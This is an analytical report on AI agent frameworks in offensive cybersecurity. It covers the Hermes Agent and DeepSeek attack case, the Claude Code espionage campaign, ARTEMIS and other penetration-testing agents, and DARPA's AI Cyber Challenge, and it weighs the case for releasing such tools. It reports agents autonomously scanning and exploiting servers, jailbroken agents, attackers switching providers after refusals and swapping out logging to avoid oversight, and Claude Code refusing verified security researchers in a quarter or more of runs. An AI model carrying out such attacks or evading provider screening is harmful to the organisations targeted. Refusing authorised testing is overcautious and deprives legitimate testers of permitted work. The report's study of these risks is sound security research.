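The best-documented case involves Hermes Agent, an open-source framework from the AI company Nous Research. On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how a hacker in Zhuhai, China, had connected the framework to a DeepSeek model and told it to look for victims. Unit 42 could see the operation in unusual detail because the agent, while carrying out one of the hacker's orders, started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's scripts, target lists, access keys and session logs to the internet.

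The framework gave the model a command line, a way to receive orders through the messaging app Telegram, and "skills", which are stored procedures the agent can reuse. The DeepSeek model wrote code, assessed flaws, and chose targets and next steps. The hacker wrote two more skills, including one for searching FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The hacker also connected a free program that offered more FOFA searches and scans. The exploits came from GitHub, where other people had already published them.

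In a session on 7 May 2026, the hacker appears to have given the agent one task and no further instructions. The agent started with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded an exploit, found 84 installations and identified one running a vulnerable version, but the exploit depended on settings that this installation did not have. The agent then compared ten families of products and switched to n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks, which had 25,209 exposed installations in China alone. In a sample of about 100, it found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. Scans of more than 50 other machines also found nothing usable, and the recovered log ends there without a break-in.

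The hacker had more success working by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the hacker took data from three organisations through a flaw in a Citrix product and executed commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a programming notebook. The total of more than 460 targets covers both the manual and the automated work, but IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) attributes all of them to the agent.

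Hermes Agent has no known victims in the best-documented case. Unit 42 still says the attack failed narrowly, because slightly more careless server settings would have let the agent in, and that seems right. Its claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes" seems high for a session that surveyed ten product families and sampled about 100 machines. Even a smaller saving would matter, though, because an agent that costs little to run can fail many times before it finds a badly configured server.

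### DeepSeek Harness and its "Red Team" version

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the model in that case, published its own framework, DeepSeek Harness, on 13 August 2026. Its slogan is "Everything is a plugin". Developers can replace the models, the tools, the storage and even the loop that keeps the agent going, each separately and without touching the main code. DeepSeek released the source code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

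Three months later, Italy's cybersecurity agency named "DeepSeek Harness – Red Team" as one of the four tools criminals used most in AI-agent attacks on Italian targets. (A red team is a group of testers who act as attackers.) According to Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI*, a coordinating agent plans the attack and assigns work to five others, which gather information, sort the machines they find, look for flaws, break in and set up lasting access.

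Given how DeepSeek built the software, the Red Team version is most likely one or more plugins on top of the general framework, though Punto Informatico does not describe it that way or name its author. The difference between the framework and the Red Team version matters for assigning responsibility. The Hacker News lists the tool as "DeepSeek Harness", next to ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, which makes a general framework look like a hacking product. Punto Informatico writes that all four tools began as penetration-testing software, which fits the Red Team version but not DeepSeek's own software.

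Neither article gives a victim count for DeepSeek Harness. The Italian warning is good evidence that attackers had adapted the framework, but it does not show how much they achieved with it.

### Claude Code, where one company supplied both parts

Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it that November. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's framework for programmers, with the company's Claude models. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and said that it had targeted about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first documented autonomous cyberattack. The paper notes that Claude made errors of reasoning and method, but that the campaign still compromised several networks at once, using open-source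 penetration-testing tools that the agent directed almost independently.

Claude Code is proprietary and the Claude models run only on hosted servers, so this was in principle the most controlled of the three setups. It was also the only one in which an agent is known to have broken into a system. This shows that keeping a general framework closed will not keep it from attackers if anyone can sign up to use it. It does not show that closed frameworks are more dangerous than open ones, since the state-sponsored group that used Claude Code probably had better operators than the lone hacker in Zhuhai.

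The closed arrangement helped afterwards, because Anthropic could see the attackers' requests on its own servers and banned their accounts as it identified them. Nous Research had no comparable view of what the hacker in Zhuhai was doing with Hermes Agent.

### Who could have stopped the attacks

At least four parties had some chance to intervene in attacks like these, and each had a different weakness.

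| Party | What it can do | Why this may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the framework | Leave out risky extras; require a person's approval for some actions | Users of open code can delete the restrictions, and the author cannot see private copies |
| Author of a plugin or skill | Withhold it, or give it only to known testers | An attacker can write another one |
| Provider of the model | Refuse requests and close accounts | This works only on the provider's own servers, and attackers can change provider |
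| Host of the code, such as GitHub | Remove a project | Copies survive elsewhere |

Hermes Agent's developers could easily have left out a bundled skill meant for getting around models' safeguards, but they could have done little else about this hacker. A rule requiring approval before each command would have slowed every user, and the hacker could have removed it. The hacker also wrote the attack skills, so nobody else could have withheld them. The developer who made the Red Team version of DeepSeek Harness had a more useful choice about whether to release it, since the attackers wanted something that somebody else had already prepared.

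Model providers were in the best position to intervene in the Hermes case. Unit 42's records show that the hacker was connecting to DeepSeek's own hosted service, even though DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. IANS stresses that the hacker's model and framework were both free to obtain, but DeepSeek could still have closed the account. Unit 42 reports no sign that it did.

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after continued attempts it disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary by a University of Texas security centre, says the hacker used neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex for attacks, but the evidence on Codex is less clear. The hacker had given Codex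 full access to folders where exploits were under development and had limited the storage of its responses, and Unit 42 noticed a correlation between those folders and the attacks that worked. OpenAI's refusals may have stopped only some requests.

When an attacker's framework uses a hosted model, it sends every request to the provider's servers. The provider can read each request, connect it with earlier ones from the same account, and stop answering. If the attacker runs downloaded weights instead, the requests stay on the attacker's machine or a rented server, so the provider can't see them or cut off access. The company renting out the server could still shut it down, but it would first have to find out what the attacker was doing.

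Companies that host models can still prevent some misuse by closing accounts, because large models need expensive hardware. That may be why a hacker who could have downloaded DeepSeek's weights paid for the hosted service instead. But open weights also allow other companies to host the same model, so an attacker who loses one account can look for a less careful host. General frameworks make it simple to switch. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, a profile on a site that tracks coding agents, lists connections to DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and to any custom service that uses a compatible format.

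Logs have a similar weakness. DeepSeek Harness records everything the model sees in an append-only session log, which should help an honest company find out what its agent did. But storage is a replaceable plugin, so an attacker can presumably swap it out. Unit 42 could read the Hermes logs only because the agent had left them in public view.

The owners of the targeted servers, rather than any of the four parties, stopped the automated attacks in the Hermes case by requiring a login or leaving a risky setting off. In *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026), the head of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise says that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The centre wants organisations to install critical security updates within 24 hours. This advice is sensible but demanding, since most businesses in the UK survey cited by Murphy and Stone had no policy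 of installing them within two weeks.

### Millions of ordinary users and a few expensive attackers

The usual argument for releasing a general framework is that withholding it would prevent far more legitimate use than malicious use. Legitimate users almost certainly do outnumber malicious ones. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) reports 1.54 million daily users in the week to 4 November, up from 271,000 five weeks earlier. The figure comes from DeepSeek and excludes anyone who uses the framework with another provider instead of DeepSeek's official model service. Amplifying reports about 827,000 downloads in a week from npm, a public store of software packages, though the number of users may differ.

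The plugins people build with the framework also look ordinary. Users had made about 35,000 by early November, and about 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. The examples in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026), a Chinese news report, include a workspace for planning videos, a tool that turns articles into web pages, and a reader for scientific papers with translation and notes. DeepSeek chose these examples and was unlikely to pick a hacking plugin. Even so, if a different criminal ran each of the 8,427 ARTEX consoles in the crawl data and all of them moved to DeepSeek Harness, they would make up about half a percent of its daily users.

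Legitimate users far outnumber attackers, but the total harm could still exceed the total benefit because one attacker can do much more harm than one user gains. Suppose each of the 1.54 million users gains $100 a year from the framework, a made-up but modest figure. The total benefit is then $154 million a year. The 8,427 criminals would offset it if each did about $18,000 of damage a year, and 100 very capable criminals would offset it if each did $1.54 million. Either amount seems possible for someone who breaks into companies for a living.

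Recent cases show how many targets one operator can reach. *Dentro Cairn* (Fadda, 2026) describes an attack that breached more than 100 online retailers in four countries with an instruction of fewer than 100 characters and a budget of $5,000, or less than $50 a company. La Nación's *Cómo un pirata chino usó agentes de IA y US$5000* (2026) puts the number lower, at dozens of websites, but the cost per site would still be low. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an agent running on a DeepSeek model spent two weeks attacking a European telecom company. *Jailbroken DeepSeek Agent Evades Antivirus in Telecom Attack* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent reached a database holding millions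 of patient records.

These cases make the large-loss reply plausible, but they are weak evidence for withholding a general framework. The attack on the retailers used Cairn, an offensive framework, so it is little evidence of what DeepSeek Harness or Hermes Agent added to anyone's abilities. Counts of targets and exposed records also don't measure losses, and successful attacks are more likely to become public. On 24 November the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* stated that every such attack the NCSC knew of in Switzerland had compromised the victim. Three days later, Constantin reported a count of five attacks, three of them on infrastructure operators, of which two had succeeded.

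If DeepSeek had kept its framework private, legitimate users and attackers could both have turned to Hermes Agent or a commercial product, so the release accounts for only part of the benefit and harm from the framework's use. Switching would not be equally easy for both groups, however. Dotterrer and colleagues observe that an individual can deploy attacking agents with very little infrastructure, while defensive automation needs integration, testing and coordination across an organisation. A company that has built its defences around one framework would therefore find it harder to switch than a lone hacker would.

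On this evidence, refusing to release a general framework seems a poor way to prevent attacks. Withholding an attack plugin is better targeted, because someone translating a scientific paper loses nothing without the Red Team version. But the million ordinary users are then no longer a reason to release the software, which leaves the original problem that testers and criminals want the same tool. The benefit of withholding may also shrink over time. Dotterrer and colleagues report that models used to need specialised offensive frameworks for multi-stage attacks, and that the strongest models increasingly manage attacks across several machines without additional infrastructure.

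## Stanford's ARTEMIS and what researchers publish or withhold

The attacks with ARTEX and Hermes Agent show that criminals find frameworks useful, but not how much a framework adds to the model inside it. Researchers can better estimate this by running one model in several frameworks against the same target. A team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI did this on a working university network, and had ten human professionals attack the same network for comparison. The team published the results and the code of its own framework, ARTEMIS, in December 2025.

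### A live test against ten professionals

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the tests in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000, asked for at least ten hours of work, and provided an account with a student's access rights. University IT staff helped check and fix the flaws found.

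In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent keeps a list of tasks and hands them to other agents, with instructions for each. A separate module tries to reproduce every flaw before the framework reports it. ARTEMIS splits long jobs into sessions, summarising its progress and clearing the context before it resumes. This let it work for 16 hours, though Lin and colleagues scored only the first ten hours, to match the humans.

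Each flaw earned points for how hard it was to find, how hard it was to exploit and how serious it was, with seriousness weighted from 1 for an informative finding to 8 for a critical one. Confirming a flaw without exploiting it subtracted a fifth of the exploitation points instead of adding them all. In an invented example, a critical flaw rated 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation would earn 17 points if exploited (4 + 5 + 8) and 11 if only confirmed (4 − 1 + 8). This scoring rewards difficult attacks more than ordinary penetration testing does, so the ranking is a better guide to skill than to danger, since a criminal who gets in with a default password does just as much harm as one who uses a difficult attack.

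The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second, with 95.2 points to the winner's 111.4. It used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and cost $59 an hour, and 9 of its 11 reports were valid. The other version used only GPT-5 and cost $18.21 an hour, but it came seventh with 53.2 points, and only 6 of its 11 reports were valid. Shahriar and colleagues pair the second-place result with a cost of about $18 an hour, less than a third of what that version cost. Its actual cost was close to the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a human tester. Neither version's cost includes the researcher who watched the agents throughout or the work of sorting out the invalid reports.

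Some of ARTEMIS's errors were elementary. It reported logging in with default passwords when the site had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page for remote access, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same product and moved on. But it broke into an old server that every human had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

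The IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The results therefore show how well the agents find and exploit flaws when nobody tries to stop them, which is closer to the situation of an authorized tester than that of an intruder.

### How much the framework added

Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in five frameworks, which gives a direct if rough comparison.

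| Framework running GPT-5 | Valid reports | Score | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | First 10 hours counted |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | Under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent, a single-agent research framework | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | Just under 2 hours |
| Incalmo, built for attacks across several machines | None | None | Stalled while exploring the network |
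| MAPTA, a multi-agent website tester | None | None | Refused the task |

With the same model, ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as much as CyAgent and 38% more than Codex. These differences are large, but the samples were too small for statistical tests and the running times were very unequal. Codex earned its points in under 20 minutes and stopped, so a user could have run it 30 times in the ten hours that ARTEMIS had. Many of those runs would have found the same flaws again, but some would probably have found new ones. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex with GPT-5 twice on the same 104 website-hacking challenges. It solved 70 each time and 81 across the two attempts. Part of ARTEMIS's advantage may be that it keeps trying, which a short script could also make Codex do by restarting it.

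Another part is that GPT-5 never refused the work inside ARTEMIS, though it did inside MAPTA. Shahriar and colleagues describe this as models refusing when used directly and complying once inside a framework, but the refusals in this study came from models already inside other frameworks. How a framework presents the task seems to matter more than whether there is a framework.

ARTEMIS made little difference on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles. It solved 48.6% of them with GPT-5, while the same model in CyAgent solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They say that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge to the model and mainly improves planning in large, messy environments. If so, tests that use short puzzles will underestimate how much such a framework helps someone attack a company.

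David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, compared designs more systematically, with 600 runs on 20 small programs that each contained a deliberate flaw. They kept the tools, prompts and budget the same and varied how the agents were organised. A single agent found and proved the flaw in 50.8% of runs. Three agents working separately, with the system keeping the best result, reached 64.2%. A central planner that passed its top idea to a specialist managed 36.7%, worse than one agent alone, probably because the system committed to the planner's first guess. More elaborate frameworks are thus not always more capable. The best design here was little more than three attempts at the same job, and it cost $0.143 per proven flaw, compared with $0.058 for the single agent.

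The choice of design changed the success rate by 27.5 percentage points, while the choice among three models changed it by only 4.5. But the three models were about equally good at these tasks, so this does not show that frameworks generally matter more than models.

A better agent framework may help attackers more than legitimate users. When the agents could read the target's source code, using three independent agents instead of one raised the success rate from 68.3% to 75.0%. Without the code, it rose from 33.3% to 53.3%. A company testing its own software can supply the source code, but an outside attacker often cannot. This is only weak evidence, because the test programs were tiny and many legitimate testers also work without the code.

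### Whether stronger models need less framework

An agent's success rate can rise with better models even as the framework accounts for a smaller share of it. Cochise's success rate grew by a factor of 16 to 25 with newer models, but that figure is for the whole agent. If a plain programming agent improves as much over the same period, cochise helps people no more than it did before. The earlier example in which u grew twentyfold is therefore pessimistic if the release is harmful and optimistic if it is useful.

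In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found that a simple agent solved 9 of 30 website-hacking challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Adding a planner and an evaluator to the GPT-5 version left the total at 19 but raised the number of successful runs from 45 to 53 out of 90 and cut the average cost per challenge from $0.90 to $0.59. The researchers tested these additions only with GPT-5, and they might have helped GPT-4.1 more.

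Dhakal and colleagues compared plain Codex with published results from specialised hacking frameworks, matching the models as closely as they could. The specialised frameworks kept some advantage, but newer models narrowed it. In some comparisons plain Codex came out ahead, but there it used a newer model than the specialised framework did. These results show that waiting for a better model can replace building a better framework, though the newer model might do better still in a specialised framework.

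*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a framework with 630 lines of code, a third or less of the core code in the rival frameworks they measured. Happe and Cito expect a given task to need less framework as models improve. On a practice Windows network, their framework took over all three domains (groups of centrally managed machines) in three of five runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and did the same with Claude Opus 4.7. An even simpler general-purpose agent got a first foothold in pilot runs but could not extend it across the network, so a little structure seems to have mattered a good deal there.

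Evidence from outside security is mixed on how much agent frameworks help. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that frameworks help most when a model makes errors they can correct, but can turn a stronger model's correct answers into wrong ones. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), each of two strong models could solve every task in a set of research-reproduction tasks with at least one framework, so whenever either model failed, a different framework would have let it succeed.

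Frameworks probably help stronger models less on short tasks, but whether this holds for long attacks on real networks is still unknown. A good test would run a weak and a strong model, each with and without the same framework, on a network like the university's. If frameworks help weaker models most, they are especially useful to attackers who run small open-weight models on their own machines to avoid a provider's screening. They are also useful to organisations that need to keep their data away from a provider, which is one of the reasons Happe and Cito give for building frameworks.

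### The reasons for publishing ARTEMIS

Lin and colleagues gave four reasons for publishing their code. They said that offensive agents serve testers as well as attackers, and that publishing adds minimal risk because other researchers have released similar work and such tools are easy to make. They also said that regulators need evidence about what agents can do, and that science depends on transparent, reproducible work. In addition, they argued that human testing is too expensive to do continuously and that many organisations cannot access closed products such as XBOW.

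Only the claim of minimal added risk addresses what attackers gain from the release, and it fits poorly with the paper's report that ARTEMIS "significantly outperforms existing scaffolds". A small gain for attackers would also mean a small gain for testers, as with any defence based on prior availability. The paper's results allow a first estimate of that gain. Anyone could already run GPT-5 in Codex, and compared with that setup ARTEMIS added about 14.6 points, or two valid findings, but ran for much longer. The second-place version of ARTEMIS may add more, but nobody ran its mixture of models in Codex. Lin and colleagues did not use these numbers when they explained the release.

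The other reasons for publishing the code are weaker than they look. Calling the tool dual-use restates the problem. Regulators can learn from the results without the code. Reproducibility is normally a good reason to publish code, but outsiders cannot repeat this experiment without the university's network, and Lin and colleagues leave building a runnable replica to future work.

Low cost is the best argument for the release. At 40 hours a week, the GPT-5 version would cost about $38,000 a year, while an average penetration tester in the US earns about $125,000. Organisations that now do no testing could perhaps afford to test regularly. But nearly half of that version's reports were invalid, and an organisation without security staff would have trouble telling which.

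### CAI and the concentration of power

The makers of CAI, an open-source framework from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, were more concerned about who would have such tools if nobody published them. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues argue that advanced security agents should be available to everyone in the field, "not just well-funded private companies or state actors". They complain that a few large platforms dominate bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and that most small firms lack this kind of help.

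This does address marginal effects for defenders, but it leaves out the amateur criminals who can't build such tools either.

In CAI's own one-week trial, people without professional experience used it to report six flaws. The recipients confirmed or acknowledged two, marked two as duplicates, classed one as merely informative and rejected one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present this as amateurs performing comparably to experts, which is a generous reading of the results. The trial also had no group of amateurs working without CAI, so it does not measure how much CAI helped. To the extent that it does show CAI makes amateurs more capable, this applies to dishonest amateurs too. The paper also reports that more than 50,000 security professionals have adopted CAI, which suggests strong demand but does not show how many flaws they repaired.

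Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also published CAI because they think AI companies understate their models' hacking abilities by testing them without a proper framework. OpenAI had judged that o3-mini did not advance real-world exploitation enough to count as a medium risk, yet the model solved 14 hacking challenges in CAI's tests. Publishing CAI lets outsiders check such judgements. This is a good reason to publish a test framework, but only if frameworks make a real difference to what a model can do.

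Happe and Cito defend the release of cochise for nearly the opposite reason. They call offensive security research "inherently dual-use research of concern", a term from biology, but argue that cochise is so small that its offensive capability comes from the models. They add that criminals usually take ready-made tools instead of building their own. But once its code is public, cochise is a ready-made tool, though a basic one. The simpler agent also failed to get past its first foothold, which suggests that cochise's 630 lines add some capability.

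### What researchers can usefully withhold

Partial publication works best when the dangerous part of a project is easy to separate from the rest. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built from 13 Android apps, with 495 automatic checks for broken security rules. One check looks for a way to fake a phone's location, which could make the home-automation app Home Assistant unlock its owner's front door. While building and running the environment, the researchers found 23 previously unknown flaws and reported them all to the apps' maintainers.

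The researchers published the apps, the checks, the software that runs the tests, and working test cases for five of the flaws that were already public. They withheld the agents' exploits and attack logs, and will add test cases for the remaining flaws as fixes are released.

An exploit for a particular flaw becomes much less useful once users have installed the patch, so delaying publication can remove most of the danger. But in the meantime, outsiders cannot follow the attacks step by step to check the results. Cochise avoided this problem by attacking a practice network, which allowed its logs to be published without exposing anyone's real system. Neither approach helps much with the code of a general attack framework, because there is no patch to wait for.

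MobileCybench also gave attackers no new agent, since Zhang and colleagues used the existing programming agents OpenCode and Claude Code. Claude Code refused in 25.0% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5, even though Anthropic had verified the researchers for security work. Such refusals might reasonably lead a legitimate tester to prefer an open framework and an open-weight model.

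Zhang and colleagues justify publishing by referring to the reasoning in Cybench and BountyBench, two earlier sets of hacking tests, and Lin and colleagues cite the same two. Borrowing this reasoning is risky because a judgement about test puzzles does not automatically apply to a framework that can attack a live network.

An older project was more cautious. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues reported an agent that exploited 87% of a set of recently published flaws, and Lin and colleagues list it among the projects that did not open-source their materials. By 2025 another team had built CVE-Genie, which, according to Shahriar and colleagues, reproduced 428 of 841 published flaws at an average cost of $2.77. The tests differed, so the success rates are not comparable. Still, withholding one agent did not stop capable researchers from building others. It may have delayed people who could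 have used the agent but not built one, though no one seems to have measured that delay.

### How rarely researchers explain the choice

Most papers on hacking agents discuss release less than these do. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, 35 found by searching a scholarly database and 19 by following citations. Of the 54, 37 (68%) discussed ethics and 31 (57%) recognised that someone could misuse the agent. Only 8 (15%) reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers, while 21 released their code.

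The researchers were much more careful about their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described precautions such as isolating the agent from other systems. These precautions don't stop someone who downloads the agent from using it to attack a hospital.

Papers that released code or attack prompts acknowledged possible misuse more often than those that did not (70% versus 44%). Awareness of misuse therefore seems to do little to discourage release, though the audit covered only what researchers wrote, and some may have thought harder about the question than their papers suggest.

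David and Gervais write that any release of offensive agents "requires strict access control", but their code and prompts are on GitHub for anyone to download. There may be a good defence of this, since they tested the agents only on tiny practice programs and similar designs were already public, but they do not offer it.

Most of the published reasons for release are statements of good intentions that do not address its marginal effects. The ARTEMIS and cochise papers claim that release adds little risk, and the CAI paper explains which defenders would otherwise go without, but none of the three estimates how much testers and criminals would each gain over the best free alternative. In the audit, only four of the 54 papers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision to go ahead.

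Security conferences have begun to demand more. USENIX Security, a leading one, now requires authors to analyse who could be harmed and to list either their safeguards or the remaining risks, and it can reject papers that don't comply. Happe and Cito doubt this will change much, because authors can meet most of the new rules by describing the danger. Their own checklist covers misuse, future models and advice for defenders, but not whether readers could already get an equally good framework elsewhere.

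## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the release of agents that repair software

ARTEMIS finds flaws and leaves the repairs to people. A developer worried about helping attackers could instead build an agent that also writes the repairs, and leave out whatever is useful only for breaking in. The largest trial of this approach is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built autonomous systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software. After the semifinal, DARPA (2024) announced that to compete in the final or accept prizes, teams had to agree to release their systems.

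DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, was less defensive than the AI Cyber Challenge. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the AI Cyber Challenge winners' account of their own system, reports that the earlier contest's systems exploited flaws as well as detecting and patching them, though only in simplified programs on a testbed. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software and required proof that a flaw existed, but not a working exploit.

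### The final and its results

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organisers and members of three competing teams, give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, mostly modelled on previously discovered ones, across 24 open-source projects.

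The scoring favoured repair over finding flaws. An input that triggered a flaw earned one or two points, and a working patch earned three to six. Teams could earn up to seven more points for correctly linking the two, and lose up to seven for a wrong link. The team 42-b3yond-6ug scored second highest for finding flaws but finished sixth, largely because it lost most of its patch points to a fault in its software.

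Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37% and 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with 11 patches, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that independent engineers reproduced 27 issues, but the affected projects do not regard some of them as security problems.

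DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers more than repairs, because its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any success as a task, including proving that a flaw exists. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The $8,300 figure overstates what a repair would cost a single user, because the teams duplicated each other's work, but $152 probably understates it.

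Much of this capability was already available to both attackers and defenders. In later tests, Zhang, Park and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. Claude Code, given the crash data, correctly patched 33. They conclude that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. But six of the seven finalists' systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

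### What people have done with the systems since

DARPA said all seven systems would carry licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Four came out on the day of the results, and the rest were due within weeks. Approved licences can't restrict what people use the software for, so attackers may run these systems as freely as the people who maintain open-source projects.

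For months, few people could run the released systems. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven and judged them largely unusable outside their original teams, because they depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues had a reason to stress the problem, since they were presenting a framework to solve it. Their own comparison lists three finalists with versions that run on one machine. By August 2026, they were describing "the majority" of the systems, rather than all of them, as largely unusable.

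Their framework, OSS-CRS, runs parts of such systems on a single server. They found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects using the bug-finding parts of Atlantis, with a $50 language-model budget and up to 24 hours for each project. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now hosts OSS-CRS and another finalist's system, FuzzingBrain.

Most of the results so far come from the people who built the systems. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain's team has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta, the winner, has found 25 in 16 projects. These counts are better evidence of benefit than any published for ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI. But nobody seems to have reported how many outside maintainers run the systems, or whether attackers do. DARPA and other agencies offered $1.4 million to teams that show they have deployed their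 technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. The agencies evidently did not expect publication alone to lead to adoption.

### What the design includes and leaves out

The finalists' systems need more from the user than ARTEX does. They need the program's source code, a way to build it, and a test harness, which is a small program that feeds inputs to one part of the software. They return an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, and usually a patch. They don't scan networks, steal passwords or move from one machine to another.

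Such choices can make uplift unequal. In an earlier example, the benefit was $20 million and the harm was $25 million. Suppose leaving out the network tools reduces legitimate users' uplift by a tenth and malicious users' uplift by half. The benefit falls to $18 million and the harm to $12.5 million, so the release now has a net benefit of $5.5 million. These numbers are invented, but they show that an omission can be worthwhile even if it makes attacks harder without preventing them.

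How much each restriction helps depends on the target and the attacker's skill. Requiring source code favours a company that checks its own private software, but not the maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer program that was among the challenge projects, because anyone can download curl's code. Leaving out network tools stops a novice who needs one program to do everything, but an experienced attacker could use the system to find a flaw and ARTEX to carry out the rest of the attack.

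Zhang, Park and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the systems to generate exploits automatically. They argue that publication is justified because the systems repair flaws as well as find them, which lets defenders act before attackers do. This argument would be stronger if users could not run the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them.

### How easily the finder and the repairer come apart

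Chin and colleagues turned three bug-finding parts of Atlantis into independent programs and added a separate repair program based on Claude Code. Each took about one to four person-days, and the main search methods stayed almost unchanged. Someone new to the code would probably need longer, since Chin and several colleagues belong to Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis. But an attacker may not need to separate the parts, because they could run the whole system and ignore the patches it produces.

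An agent that repairs software is much less useful without one that finds flaws. Most of the finalists' repair agents relied on crash data to locate the fault, and they did badly when a flaw left little trace. The systems all failed to patch the same seven planted Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops. Three teams wrote patches for flaws they had not managed to trigger, but submitted them late and sparingly because they lost points for wrong patches.

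Repairs are also harder to check than flaws. A computer can confirm that an input crashes a program by running the program on that input, but a patch can stop the crash, pass all the project's tests and still be wrong. Expert reviewers rejected 20 of 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check. A common mistake was to stop an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting its cause. The two highest-placed teams did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that a later review of 630 AI-written patches found 20–40% of them wrong. If a system that both finds and repairs flaws is published, anyone can therefore use it to get confirmed flaws, but maintainers still need experts to review its repairs.

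A developer could publish only the repairer, which would suit maintainers who already receive more reports than they can handle. Chin and colleagues mention that curl ended its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and that the maintainers of the video-processing program FFmpeg criticised Google for reporting valid flaws without patches. Attackers would gain much less from a repairer, though its analysis of a crash might help them write an exploit.

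GitHub's open-source Taskflow Agent is closer to a tool that only finds flaws. In the demonstration in *Community-powered security with AI*, it reads a published report of a flaw, locates the file responsible and looks there for similar mistakes, but does not write a patch. GitHub argues that people who share their knowledge of how to find flaws can eliminate them far more quickly. It does not discuss the fact that attackers can use that knowledge too.

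### Why equal investment may favour attack first and defence later

Even a finder that helps both sides equally may eventually favour defence. In a 2019 paper, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled an attacker and a defender who search the same software for the same limited set of flaws. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If there are N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, the defender finds D, and the two searches are unrelated, the expected number of usable flaws is:

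A × (N − D) / N

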